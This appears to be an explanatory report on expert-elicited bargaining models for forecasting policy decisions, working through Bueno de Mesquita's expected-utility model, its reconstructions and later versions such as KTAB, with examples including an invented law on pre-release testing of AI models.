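# Expert-elicited agent-based models for forecasting the policy decisions of AI actors

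## What does this kind of model forecast, and what must it be told?

An expert-elicited agent-based model is a computer simulation of a negotiation. Experts on a dispute supply a few numbers about each person, group or institution with a stake in it. In each round, the program calculates which participants would press which others to give way, then shifts their positions accordingly. The forecast is the outcome where the simulated bargaining settles. Political scientists have used such models since the 1980s to forecast treaties, legislation and the policies of foreign governments. The best known is the expected-utility model of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University.

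In 1984, when Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, was ailing, Bueno de Mesquita used the model to forecast who would run the country after him. This was one of his earliest published forecasts. He narrowed the field to Ali Khamenei, then president, and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of the parliament. The contest was close, he wrote, but "the advantage seems to lie with Khamenei". *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, quotes this line as its example of the model's reach. Khomeini died in June 1989. Within hours the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that picks the Supreme Leader, elected Khamenei, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs. Rafsanjani became president that August.

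The forecast compares well with what country specialists were writing at the time. The CIA's *Khamenei and Rafsanjani* (1983), a secret assessment since released, judged both men too junior as clerics to succeed Khomeini directly and considered Ayatollah Montazeri, a more senior cleric, the most likely heir. For some years that seemed right. According to MERIP's *Iran and the Gulf War*, Iranian officials announced in 1985 that the clerics had designated Montazeri as successor. He kept that position until his dismissal in 1989.

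Popular accounts overstate this success, though. Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* calls Rafsanjani a "little-known" cleric, but CIA analysts had already called him the most influential person in Iran after Khomeini, and they expected him and Khamenei to work out a division of power once Khomeini was gone. The specialists had therefore picked out the same two men as the model. Bueno de Mesquita's forecast was also only about who would dominate Iranian politics, which is a looser claim than naming the next Supreme Leader. It would still have been correct if Montazeri had taken the title while the other two ran the state. He took more of a risk in ranking the two, since analysts in another CIA assessment from the years of the Iran–Iraq war saw Rafsanjani as the front-runner to wield power, but Khamenei got the higher office.

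A leadership succession is awkward to forecast with this model because its ordinary output is a policy. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who used the model for years, explained that analysts considered a head of government vulnerable if the forecast policy was far from that leader's position (quoted in Bueno de Mesquita, 2010, *Judging Judgment*). Most of the questions that Feder and others list from the CIA years were directly about policy, such as how far France would take part in the American missile-defence programme and what the Philippines would do about US military bases.

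### One issue, three actors

The model handles one decision at a time, and someone must first place every possible outcome of that decision along a line, called the issue scale. Suppose a government is drafting a law that would require AI developers to give each new model to a public testing institute some number of days before release. The scale might run from 0 to 90 days. An actor is any person, group or institution that tries to influence the outcome. This invented case has three actors: an association of developers, the ministry writing the law, and a coalition of consumer groups. An expert on the dispute might fill in the first three columns of numbers below, and the fourth is calculated from them.

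| Actor | Position (days) | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' association | 10 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Ministry | 30 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Consumer coalition | 90 | 25 | 100 | 25 |

The position is the point on the scale that an actor currently argues for. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) specifies that this is the actor's stated or inferred negotiating position, not its ideal outcome. The developers may privately want no testing period, but if they are arguing for 10 days, their position is entered as 10. Influence is how much an actor could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Salience is the share of its effort the actor will spend on this issue, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The ministry has the most influence of the three, but it has other laws to write and will put less than a third of its effort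 into this one.

Weight is influence multiplied by salience (divided by 100 in the table, to keep the figures small). It gives two quick forecasts without simulation. The weighted mean is the average of the positions, each counted by its actor's weight: 0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.25 × 90, or 36 days. The weighted median is the position with at most half of the total weight on either side of it. Of the 100 units of weight, the developers hold 45 below the ministry's position and the coalition holds 25 above it, so the weighted median is the ministry's 30 days. The two forecasts respond differently to new information. If the developers' salience rises from 50 to 70, their weight rises to 63 out of a new total of 118. That is more than half, so the median falls from 30 days to 10, while the mean falls only to about 32.

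Real inputs are almost as simple. Scholz and colleagues reprint an example from Bueno de Mesquita's 1994 work. The issue is how many years European countries should wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. The whole dataset is three numbers for each of ten countries, giving its preferred delay, its salience and its influence. Britain wants ten years, with a salience of 90. Denmark wants four, with a salience of 100 but less than a third of Britain's influence.

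Science News reports that Bueno de Mesquita does not ask the experts about the history of the conflict, the culture of the region or what they think will happen. History can affect the forecast only through the actors' positions, influence or salience.

### Actors that decide and move

The simulation goes beyond the weighted median by calculating expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of a terrorist group deciding whether to offer talks. The group values a negotiated deal at 100, being ignored or suppressed at 0, and another attack at 40. If it thinks the government is equally likely to compromise or to suppress it, talks are worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so it offers them. If the government then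 publicly vows never to negotiate with terrorists, and the group lowers its estimate of the chance of a compromise to 0.3, talks are worth only 30 and another attack looks better. The group's choice changes because its estimate of the government has changed, while its aims and strength stay the same.

In the forecasting model, each actor decides whether to challenge each of the others, which means trying to make the other adopt its position. An actor values an outcome less the farther it is from the actor's own position. In the reconstruction by Scholz and colleagues, an actor challenges a rival whenever the expected utility of doing so exceeds that of leaving the rival alone. This calculation includes the support each side can expect from third parties. Each actor also estimates how the rival sees the same contest.

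This is what makes the model agent-based. No equation gives the final outcome directly from the table of inputs. Each actor decides for itself by the rule, some actors give way, and their new positions change the sums for everyone in the next round. In the invented case, the developers might press the ministry hard enough to bring it from 30 days down to 20. The consumer coalition would then be further from the middle than before, and in the second round it might settle for 45 days where it had held out for 90. The rounds go on until a stopping rule ends them. (The calculation behind each step is more involved than this and needs a treatment of its own.)

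The rule rests on two assumptions about people. The first is that they are out for themselves. Scholz and colleagues call the model's picture of the mind "confrontational and wholly self-interested", which is a fair description of the challenges. The second, as *An Application of Expected Utility Modeling and Game Theory in IR* (2019) explains, is that policy makers want personal satisfaction as well as their preferred policy, and may trade one for the other. The model therefore predicts that an actor who moves without being pushed will drift towards the weighted median, where the safe majority is.

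Bueno de Mesquita usually calls his work applied game theory, and the agent-based label only partly fits it. Many agent-based models simulate thousands of anonymous agents to see what pattern emerges, whereas his models cover a short list of named actors, and an expert can be asked about each one.

### Other ways to get a forecast

A statistician would approach the same question by collecting past cases. Given several hundred earlier laws, one could estimate how lobbying, public opinion and the party in power affected the result, then apply the estimates to the new law. Bueno de Mesquita grants that this works well where samples are large and each individual has little at stake, as in voting or market research. But he says it does badly when an old pattern breaks, which he thinks is most likely when decision makers face high stakes. The expected-utility model needs no earlier cases, so it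 can be applied to a new kind of decision. However, a statistical model has at least fitted some past outcomes before anyone relies on it, whereas no one can tell from the expected-utility model's inputs that its theory of bargaining is wrong for the case at hand.

Another alternative is to ask the expert for a forecast. Bueno de Mesquita argues that this confuses two skills, because experts accumulate facts about a subject but their training does not equip them to turn those facts into predictions. He relies on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose long study of political experts found them poor forecasters. The model is meant to take facts from the expert and use the theory to draw inferences from them.

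One practical reason for that division is that a computer can keep track of far more possible interactions than a person can. For a study of Iran's nuclear programme, experts named 80 relevant players, according to Science News, and Bueno de Mesquita argued that a human analyst would follow only five or six. Among six players there are 30 possible challenges, counting each direction separately, and among 80 there are 6,320.

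Branislav Slantchev, a game theorist at the University of California, San Diego, told Science News that anyone who had all this information should be able to predict the result fairly well. He still thought the model useful because it removes the ideology and prejudice from an expert's view. That seems right for the model's final calculation but less clearly so for its inputs. A score of 90 for the developers' influence is itself a judgement about power, and an expert who overrates industry lobbies will score them too high.

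Bueno de Mesquita built the method for complex negotiations and for situations in which one party might coerce another. He does not expect it to be reliable where market forces alone determine the result, and he expects it to do less well where the same parties meet so often that they trade votes across issues. The list of CIA-era questions nevertheless includes the price of crude oil, presumably because a few producers can move that market.

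### From wars to policy decisions

The model treats politics as a series of challenges because Bueno de Mesquita first developed its calculation to explain when one state attacks another, in a 1980 article and his 1981 book *The War Trap*. His 1984 paper on Iran applied the same reasoning to policy decisions inside a country, and a book on the future of Hong Kong followed in 1985. The early versions counted third parties in a way that made an actor's scores grow with the number of states in the system, which made it hard to compare one year with another. Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman fixed this in 1986, after the Iran forecast. Scholz and colleagues find the corrected structure in his publications up to 2002, and people usually mean this version when they refer to the original model.

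In 1981 Bueno de Mesquita, Jacek Kugler and A. F. K. Organski founded a consulting firm called Policon, later Decision Insights, which produced most of the forecasts. Ray and Russett report in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (1996) that by the mid-1990s it had served more than 37 private clients within eighteen months. The CIA was an early user, and Feder called the model "Policon". He tested it there more than 1,200 times, as Bueno de Mesquita recounts, and reported a high success rate that needs careful reading. The firm owns the original code and has never published it, so researchers such as Scholz and his colleagues have had to rebuild the model from the articles. In 2009 Bueno de Mesquita announced a successor in which actors are unsure how tough their rivals are.

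### Which decisions about AI

Such a model might forecast choices made by three groups of AI actors. The first is labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, which decide, for example, how many months to hold back a new model after a worrying test result. The second is legislators and regulators, who decide when a duty takes effect, a choice like the date for the car emission standards. The third is organisations that use AI in their own work, such as hospitals, banks and public agencies. An insurer, for instance, must choose what share of claims a system may decide without a human check. The outcomes in these examples can all be placed on a line, as a number of months, a date or a percentage.

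Placing the lab's delay on a line is easier than gathering the other information the model needs. To forecast the delay, an expert would have to list everyone who influences it: the chief executive, the safety staff, investors, large customers, perhaps a regulator. If the chief executive decides alone and listens to nobody, there is no bargaining to simulate. The expert would also need to know what these people argue for in closed meetings, which is harder to learn about a private company than about the governments of the European Union, whose positions researchers have collected for decades.

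The published record appears to contain no forecast of an AI decision from this family of models, and most of the systematic tests come from European Union politics. Any claim about labs or insurers is therefore an inference from other settings. The question is whether a handful of expert scores and a rule for who challenges whom can forecast what AI labs, their regulators and their customers will decide, and how much of the forecast would come from the simulation rather than the experts' scores.

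## How does the original expected-utility model turn the inputs into a forecast?

In each round, the original model takes a weighted vote on the positions, calculates for every pair of actors whether either would gain by challenging the other, and applies a rule that decides who moves and how far.

The fullest public account of these steps comes from Scholz and colleagues, who worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Bueno de Mesquita's papers contradict one another on several points that Scholz and colleagues could not settle without the firm's code. For example, his 1985 article and his 1997 paper give different formulas for how much an actor values an outcome. To measure an actor's attitude to risk, the 1985 article adds up what the actor's rivals would gain by challenging it, while the 1997 paper adds up what the actor would gain by challenging its rivals. The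 probability that an unchallenged rival stays put is 1 in the 1985 article and 0.5 in a 1986 one, and other papers give no value. One published formula can require a root of a negative number, so Scholz and colleagues rescaled it.

Several of the steps below rest on constants and rules of thumb that the theory does not supply. This is partly because Bueno de Mesquita (1997), in *A decision making model*, presented the model as a practical tool and accepted "some sacrifices in theoretical or analytic purity" to make it useful.

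### Ten countries and a vote

Scholz and colleagues tested their version on the car-emissions dispute from Bueno de Mesquita's 1994 work. The positions below are years of delay.

| Country | Position (years) | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 0.16 | 80 | 12.8 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.08 | 80 | 6.4 |
| Denmark | 4 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 |
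| Greece | 7 | 0.08 | 70 | 5.6 |
| Belgium | 7 | 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Ireland | 7 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| UK | 10 | 0.16 | 90 | 14.4 |
| France | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |
| Italy | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |

The countries that want 4 years have a combined weight of 24.8, those that want 7 have 9.3, and those that want 10 have 33.6. The total weight is 67.7, and the weighted mean is 7.39 years.

To compare any two positions, x and y, the program gives each country a vote:

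vote for x over y = weight × (distance to y − distance to x) ÷ length of the scale

The length of the scale is the gap between the lowest and highest positions, which is 6 years here. The vote is positive if the country stands nearer to x and negative if it stands nearer to y. A country that sees little difference between x and y casts a small vote.

In a vote between 7 years and 10, every country at 4 or 7 is three years closer to 7 than to 10. Three years is half the scale, so together these countries cast 34.1 × 0.5 = 17.05 votes for 7. The three countries at 10 cast 33.6 × 0.5 = 16.8 votes for 10, so 7 wins by 0.25 votes. Against 4 years, 7 wins by 21.45 votes to 12.4. Since 7 beats both alternatives, it is the weighted median.

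The weighted median wins every such contest. This is a version of the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Wise and Efird explain in *Toward the Integration of Policymaking Models and Economic Models* that Black's proof needs all the options to lie on one line and each actor to put its full weight behind whichever option is closer. Bueno de Mesquita's model breaks the second condition because its actors vote in proportion to how much they care about the difference between the options. The weighted median still wins because, under his rule, the winning position is the one with the smallest total weighted distance from all the actors, and on a line that is always the weighted median.

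### The odds of winning a challenge

If the calculation ended there, the forecast would be 7 years. The remaining steps work out whether the countries would push one another away from their opening positions, and they begin with the odds of each contest. Suppose country A challenges country B. Every country votes between their two positions by the formula above, and A's probability of winning is its share of the votes cast:

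P = votes for A's position ÷ (votes for A's position + votes for B's position)

Wise and Efird explain that the model uses a probability here because the stronger coalition in informal bargaining is more likely to win but not certain to. In a legislature, by contrast, 11 votes always beat 10.

If Germany challenges the UK, the four countries at 4 years support Germany and the three at 10 years support the UK. Belgium, Greece and Ireland are equally far from both, so their votes are zero. Germany's probability of winning is therefore 24.8 ÷ (24.8 + 33.6), or 0.425.

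The challenger's own strength counts only toward the size of its camp. Luxembourg has less than a twentieth of Germany's weight, but it also has a 0.425 chance of beating the UK because the same four countries would support it. This makes some sense if the whole camp would join the fight, but that is a strong assumption about allies with disputes of their own.

In Bueno de Mesquita's account of the model, the challenged actor, B, resists with a probability equal to its salience and otherwise gives in without a contest. Denmark, with a salience of 100, always resists, whereas Ireland, with a salience of 10, gives in nine times out of ten. Salience therefore affects both the weight an actor adds to a coalition and the probability that it resists a challenge.

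### What a challenge is worth

The next formulas put a value on each possible result. Let d be the distance between A and B as a fraction of the scale, and let r be A's risk exponent, a number that describes how cautious A is. In the reconstruction by Scholz and colleagues, the values are:

success = 2 − 4 × (0.5 − 0.5d)^r

failure = 2 − 4 × (0.5 + 0.5d)^r

stalemate = 2 − 4 × 0.5^r

The program first sets every exponent to 1, which reduces the formulas to 2d, −2d and 0. Germany and the UK are at opposite ends of the scale, so the distance d between them is 1. Germany gains 2 if it brings the UK over to 4 years and loses 2 if it must adopt the UK's 10 years. Winning over a nearer rival is worth less. Germany would gain only 1 from winning over Greece, which is halfway along the scale.

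The value of the challenge combines these results with the probabilities, where s is B's salience written as a fraction:

value of challenging = s × [P × success + (1 − P) × failure] + (1 − s) × success

Germany's expected utility from challenging the UK is 0.9 × (0.425 × 2 − 0.575 × 2) + 0.1 × 2, or about −0.07. The UK's from challenging Germany is 0.8 × (0.575 × 2 − 0.425 × 2) + 0.2 × 2, or about +0.64. The UK does better partly because its coalition is stronger and partly because Germany is a little more likely than the UK to give in without a fight.

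A then compares challenging B with leaving B alone. If A does nothing, B stays where it is with probability Q and moves to the weighted median with probability 1 − Q.

value of not challenging = Q × stalemate + (1 − Q) × (better or worse)

Whether the move is better or worse for A depends on where everyone stands. If the median lies between the two countries, as 7 lies between Germany and the UK, B's move brings it closer and A gains by waiting. If B stands between A and the median, the move takes it farther away. If A is in the middle, the answer depends on whether the median is nearer to A than B was. Let m be A's own distance from the median as a fraction of the scale. Then:

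better = 2 − 4 × (0.5 − 0.25 × (d + m))^r

worse = 2 − 4 × (0.5 + 0.25 × (d + m))^r

These two formulas are the least convincing part of the reconstruction. If the UK drifted from 10 years to 7, it would cover half the distance to Germany, so the move should be worth about 1, half the value of a full success. The formula gives 1.5 because it adds the distance remaining after the move, when one would expect that distance to be subtracted.

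For the car example, Scholz and colleagues set Q to 1, so these formulas drop out and not challenging is worth 0 to both countries. The expected gain from a challenge is the value of challenging minus the value of not challenging, which is −0.07 for Germany and +0.64 for the UK. If Q were 0.5, not challenging would be worth 0.75 to the UK, more than the 0.64 it expects from a challenge, so the UK would not challenge Germany.

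With Q and all the exponents at 1, A challenges B if A's chance of losing is below one half. A loses only if B resists and then wins. For Germany against the UK, that chance is 0.9 × 0.575, or 0.52, so Germany does not challenge. Any actor with a salience below 50, however strong its coalition, gives in without a fight more than half the time, so every actor that disagrees with it will challenge it. In this example, that applies to Luxembourg, Belgium and Ireland.

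### Which countries are cautious

The program now uses these first results to give each country its own risk exponent. For each country it adds up what all the others expect to gain by challenging it. A low total means the country is secure. The total is converted to a score R and then to the exponent r:

R = (2 × own total − largest total − smallest total) ÷ (largest total − smallest total)

r = (1 − R ÷ 3) ÷ (1 + R ÷ 3)

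R runs from −1 for the most secure country to +1 for the least secure, and r falls from 2 to 0.5 as R rises. An exponent above 1 makes a country cautious because it raises the value of a stalemate, while an exponent below 1 makes it more willing to take risks. Scholz and colleagues say that the 3 in the second formula appears arbitrary.

In the car example, the other nine countries together expect to gain 0.04 by challenging the UK, the lowest total of the ten, so the UK's exponent is 2. The total for challenging Luxembourg is the highest, 7.54, so its exponent is 0.5. Germany's total is 3.16 and its exponent is about 1.1.

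The program then repeats the expected-utility calculation with the new exponents. Success and failure against Germany are still worth 2 and −2 to the UK, since they are the ends of the scale, but it now values a stalemate at 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1. The UK's expected gain from challenging Germany falls from +0.64 to −0.36. Germany's expected gain from challenging the UK falls from −0.07 to −0.23, so neither country will challenge the other.

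In his 1985 work on war, Bueno de Mesquita reasoned that a state whose adversaries have little to gain by attacking it has probably chosen safe policies and must therefore be averse to risk. He measured each state's security against the best and worst sets of alliances it could have had. This inference is reasonable for alliances, which states choose partly for safety. In the car dispute, however, the reconstruction compares each country with the other nine, and the UK's total is low because it has a strong coalition and cares strongly about the issue. Neither fact suggests that its negotiators are averse to risk, and one could as easily argue that a country in a strong position would press its advantage.

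The exponent can also produce odd results. Luxembourg, which is risk-seeking, values a stalemate at −0.83, so its expected gain from challenging the UK rises to 0.76. The UK's expected gain from challenging Luxembourg is 0.66. In the reconstruction, when both sides expect to gain, the one with the smaller expected gain gives way. The UK would therefore lose to a country with less than a fifth of its influence.

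### Who moves, and how far

Once the program has the expected gains for both sides of a pair, it sorts the pair into one of four categories. The table describes a pair in which A has the higher expected gain.

| A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Conflict | B adopts A's position |
| Positive | Negative, smaller in size than A's | Compromise | B moves part of the way to A |
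| Positive | Negative, larger in size than A's | Capitulation | B adopts A's position |
| Negative | Negative | Stalemate | Neither moves |

No paper by Bueno de Mesquita states exactly where these boundaries fall, so Scholz and colleagues inferred them from a diagram and scattered remarks. The entry for conflict is the least certain, since Bueno de Mesquita says that conflicts have uncertain outcomes, while the reconstruction assumes that the side with more to gain wins.

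In a compromise, the size of the concession is:

concession = distance between A and B × (size of B's expected loss ÷ A's expected gain)

Germany and the UK would fall into this category if every exponent stayed at 1. Germany would concede 6 × 0.07 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.7 years, and move from 4 to about 4.7. With the recalculated exponents, the two are in stalemate, so the UK does not move Germany from 4. The formula gives a sensible result when B's expected loss grows, because B concedes more. But when A's expected gain grows and B's expected loss stays the same, B concedes less, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary bargaining.

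A country may lose several contests at once, but it can move to only one position. With the recalculated exponents, Germany loses conflicts to Greece, which wants it at 7 years, and to France and Italy, which want it at 10. Bueno de Mesquita's 1997 paper says that an actor yields to the rival better able to enforce its demand, and that it moves as little as it can when the demands are equally enforceable. The paper does not explain how to measure enforceability. If Germany treats the demands as equally enforceable, it moves to 7. If it yields to the rival with the most to gain, as Scholz and colleagues suggest for unequal demands, it moves to 10, because France and Italy each expect to gain 0.62 and Greece expects to gain 0.28. Germany has the second-largest weight in the dispute, so this choice alone can shift the median for the next round.

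After every country has moved, the program starts again from the vote with the new positions. The median, the odds and the risk exponents change, while in the reconstruction influence and salience stay as the experts set them. The forecast is the weighted median after the final round. Bueno de Mesquita describes the rounds as continuing until the actors resolve the issue, but Scholz and colleagues found no reason why the algorithm should settle, and their version runs for as many rounds as the user chooses.

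### How well the reconstruction matches the original

Scholz and colleagues could check their version against three graphs in Bueno de Mesquita's 1994 work. Each graph shows one country's view of the dispute, plotting what it expects to gain by challenging each other country against what that country expects to gain by challenging it. The graphs show country names without exact points, so Scholz and colleagues could compare only the quadrants, meaning whether each expected gain was positive or negative. In the graphs for Belgium and France, every country fell in the right quadrant.

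Scholz and colleagues put the odds of matching each graph by luck at about four in a million, giving each of nine countries a one-in-four chance. That figure is too low, because two of the nine share a position with the country whose view the graph shows, so their expected gains are exactly zero and they fall in no quadrant. The odds of matching the other seven by luck are about six in 100,000, and that still treats countries with the same position as independent, though they will often land in the same quadrant. Luck remains an unlikely explanation. But the match does not test how the program decides who moves or how far, because the quadrants do not separate compromise from capitulation, or one winner of a conflict from the other.

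Scholz and colleagues could not reproduce the published graph for the Netherlands. When they recalculated it from Luxembourg's point of view, the result matched in every quadrant, and they concluded that the published graph was in error. A labelling mistake is plausible, since the two countries hold the same position and differ mainly in salience (80 against 20), but only the original code could confirm it.

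Comparing the forecasts is a stricter check. Bueno de Mesquita's model predicted a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 years if the countries were willing to tolerate slightly longer talks. In the reconstruction, the median after the first round is 8.4 years, very close to the lower figure. From the second round to the fifth it is 9.9 years, nearly a year above the higher figure, and after that it moves again. The reconstruction therefore seems to follow the original for one round and then drift away.

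The countries agreed on 8.833 years, which was between the two published forecasts. The lower forecast missed by about half a year and the higher by about a fifth of a year. The weighted median of the opening positions, 7 years, missed by 1.8 years, and the weighted mean missed by 1.4. In this dispute, the simulated bargaining improved on the experts' numbers alone by moving the predicted outcome towards the strong 10-year camp. But this is a single case that the model's inventor chose as an illustration. He also published two forecasts, and the table of inputs doesn't show whether the countries were prepared for longer talks.

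The reconstruction failed on the other example that Scholz and colleagues report trying, which comes from the 1997 paper and has a "Sultan" among its actors. Although that paper differs from the 1994 work mainly in its example, the program gave "wildly different results" from the published ones, whether Q was 0.5 or 1. Scholz and colleagues judged it premature to build software agents on the model.

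Eftekhari and Rahimi (2014), in *Preana*, blamed the fixed value of Q. They calculated Q separately for each pair of actors, as the chance that the rival gets through the round without losing to anyone else. They report reproducing Bueno de Mesquita's results with over 90 per cent accuracy in every example they tried, including the car dispute and an oil-price case. The oil-price case has seventeen actors, including a Sultan, and appears to be the one Scholz and colleagues had failed to reproduce.

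Eftekhari and Rahimi's formula for Q has a flaw. For each other actor, it adds the probability that the actor does not resist to the probability that the rival would beat that actor, and then multiplies the sums together. The second probability should count only in cases where the actor resists. Because the formula always counts it in full, a sum can exceed 1. For Ireland, which fails to resist 90 per cent of the time, this happens whenever the rival's chance of beating it is above 10 per cent. Eftekhari and Rahimi also have each actor compare its own expected gain with its estimate of the rival's, whereas Scholz and colleagues compare the two sides' own calculations. If a version with these differences can still reproduce the published forecasts, matching the forecasts is not enough to identify the original algorithm.

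Researchers who want code they can inspect can also use an open-source toolkit from the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center in Riyadh. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) uses this toolkit and describes its model as similar to Bueno de Mesquita's 1997 one. The model is only similar, so researchers cannot use it to determine what the original code does either. The success rates that Feder reported from the CIA came from the firm's own program. Anyone who runs a public version has to choose a value for Q, a rule for accepting offers, and the number of rounds, and cannot assume that those success rates will carry over.

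## What did later versions change?

The original model uses a rival's salience as the chance that it will resist a challenge. Salience is a poor guide to toughness, since a ministry may care a lot about a law and still give way at the first threat. Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 model separates salience from toughness. Actors make offers and threats without knowing how a rival will react, and they revise their estimates as the rival responds.

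### Offers, threats and guesses about the rival

The program works through a short game for every pair of actors, once from each side. Actor A decides whether to make a proposal. B can accept it or make a counter-proposal. If they do not agree, either can offer a compromise or try to coerce the other. An actor under coercion backs down or resists, and resistance leads to what Bueno de Mesquita calls a costly clash. If neither makes a proposal, the status quo continues. He took this structure from a model of international conflict that he and Lalman published in 1992.

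Each actor has two traits that its rivals cannot see. A hawk would rather force a rival to give in, even at a cost, while a dove would rather compromise. A retaliatory actor defends itself when coerced, while a pacific one yields to avoid further costs. Every actor starts by assigning each rival a 0.5 probability of being a hawk and a 0.5 probability of being retaliatory.

Invented numbers for the AI testing law illustrate how these beliefs matter. Suppose the developers' association is deciding whether to threaten the ministry. It values a full win at 80 and expects 50 from either a compromise or a clash, before deductions. Making the threat takes off 10, and meeting resistance takes off another 30. The threat is therefore worth 70 if the ministry backs down and 10 if it retaliates. If the association believes the two responses are equally likely, the threat is worth 40 on average.

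The developers could instead offer a compromise. A dove would accept, which is worth 50 to the developers. A hawk would respond with a threat of its own, and if the developers' best reply to that is worth 25, the offer is worth 37.5 on average. The developers therefore make the threat.

Now suppose that the ministry has already rejected an opening offer, and that a retaliatory ministry would do so 60 per cent of the time and a pacific one 40 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

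(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

At 0.6 the threat is worth only 34, and the developers offer a compromise instead. In the full model, the rejection rates come from the game's equilibrium rather than being inputs. In equilibrium, each actor's plan is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with the actors' plans.

### How proposals become a forecast

A challenger in the original model always demands that its rival adopt its position, but an actor in the 2011 model can demand less. The program chooses the proposal that would leave the rival indifferent between compromising and imposing costs on the proposer, which makes intermediate offers common.

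Only credible proposals count, and credibility depends on a new input called resolve. Despite the name, a higher score means the actor is more willing to compromise. An actor at 0 refuses every compromise, and an actor at 100 will take any deal. A proposal is credible if its distance from the target's position, as a percentage of the scale, is less than the target's resolve. If the ministry's position is 30 days on a 90-day scale and its resolve is 40, it will consider proposals less than 36 days away, so a proposal of 60 days counts but one of 90 days does not. A proposal that the target would accept under coercion counts at any distance.

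Each actor then moves to the weighted mean of the credible proposals it has received. The forecast for the round is the weighted mean of all credible proposals, averaged with the figures for the rounds just before and after. The original model instead moves an actor towards a single rival and uses a weighted median as its forecast.

Resolve also affects how much an actor values a rival's stance:

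value to A of B's stance = [1 − (gap in positions)²]^θ × [1 − (gap in resolve)²]^β

Both gaps are measured as fractions of their scales. The exponents θ and β set how much the policy and the willingness to settle matter, respectively. They must be positive and add up to no more than 1, but the article gives no values for them.

### What is theory and what is a rule of thumb

Bueno de Mesquita uses game theory for the sequence of moves, the hidden traits, the updating of beliefs and the equilibrium within each pair's game. Because game theory has no way to solve a game among a dozen actors who do not know how long they will be bargaining, he breaks the negotiation into pairs, allows for third parties when he calculates the odds, and has actors look only one round ahead.

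Bueno de Mesquita also has to decide when the simulated talks end. The program stops when the actors' total payoff is about to fall in the next round, or when their total utility, which also counts the contests they join as third parties, is about to fall. He describes these as examples of his "arbitrary heuristic rules". Under these rules, the program can stop while some actors would still gain from delay.

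Further rules of thumb set the model's four costs: making a threat, meeting resistance to it, resisting someone else's threat and giving in to one. Others change each actor's influence, salience and resolve from round to round, while the reconstructed original keeps influence and salience fixed. The article does not spell out these rules, so students and researchers cannot rebuild the program from it, though they can run versions through Bueno de Mesquita's website. He expects that other people's rules would be about as good as his, and he left testing them to future work.

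He reports that the forecasts become less accurate when the actors know their rivals' traits, which supports keeping that uncertainty in the model, although he gives no figures. The starting belief of 0.5 is harder to defend. An expert may know that one company sues every regulator and another never does, but the model gives both the same initial chance of being retaliatory. Resolve captures only part of the difference, because it measures willingness to accept a distant deal, and an actor can be rigid about policy and still give in under pressure.

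### KTAB, a toolkit with open code

The programs behind published forecasts in this field are rarely made public, so Lucas and Payne rebuilt four of the models in *Usefulness of Agent-Based Simulation in Testing Collective Decision-Making Models*. They also ran their versions at different levels of rounding, a detail that written descriptions may leave out.

KAPSARC, a research centre in Riyadh, released the open-source KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB). KTAB's spatial model of politics resembles the original model. The main difference is that it gives every position a probability of winning, whereas the original produces a single outcome.

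KTAB calculates the odds for each pair of positions as the original model does, then models a long series of contests in which the current favourite repeatedly faces other positions. Each position's probability is the share of time it spends as favourite. In the testing-law example, the probability that 30 days beats 10 days is 0.55, that 30 days beats 90 days is 0.75, and that 10 days beats 90 days is 0.71. If every rival position is equally likely to come up next, the long-run shares are about 46.5 per cent for 30 days, 37.9 per cent for 10 days and 15.6 per cent for 90 days. The most likely result is still the weighted median, 30 days, but its probability is below 50 per cent.

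The user must also choose how an actor's satisfaction falls as the outcome moves away from its position. Wise and Efird give an example with six actors on a scale from 0 to 1, three between 0.13 and 0.25 and three between 0.84 and 0.93, and the two groups have almost equal influence. If satisfaction drops sharply with even a small departure, the best-supported outcomes are 0.25 and 0.84, and a tiny change in the inputs can switch the forecast from one to the other. If actors hardly mind small departures but strongly dislike large ones, the forecast is 0.54, which no actor proposed. The experts' scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption they may never have discussed.

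### Several issues at once

*Multidimensional Bargaining Using KTAB* (Wise, Lester and Efird, 2016) extended the toolkit to decisions that involve several issues. An actor's position becomes a list of numbers, one for each issue, and the actor has a separate salience for each. The program measures how far a proposal is from an actor's position as an average over the issues, weighted by that actor's saliences.

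Two actors can then want the same package, have the same influence and care equally about the law as a whole, yet disagree about which of two compromises is better. A developer might prefer a shorter testing period to a smaller fine, while a cloud provider might prefer the reverse. An actor with no stake in an issue accepts whatever the others propose on it. The weighted median no longer determines the outcome, since each issue has its own median, which a different actor may hold.

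The extra detail increases the work for experts, who must give 30 scores for ten actors on one issue but 70 for the same actors on three. Wise and colleagues suggest first checking whether actors' positions on the different issues are correlated. If actors who want long testing periods also want large fines, one scale for strictness may be enough.

### Reform of China's state energy firms

*Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* used KTAB to forecast how far China would open oil and gas production to private companies. It drew on interviews with industry and think-tank experts from the third quarter of 2014 and modeled two issues separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One scale measured how open the rules would be to private firms, and the other how far the state would cut back the dominant company, China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC).

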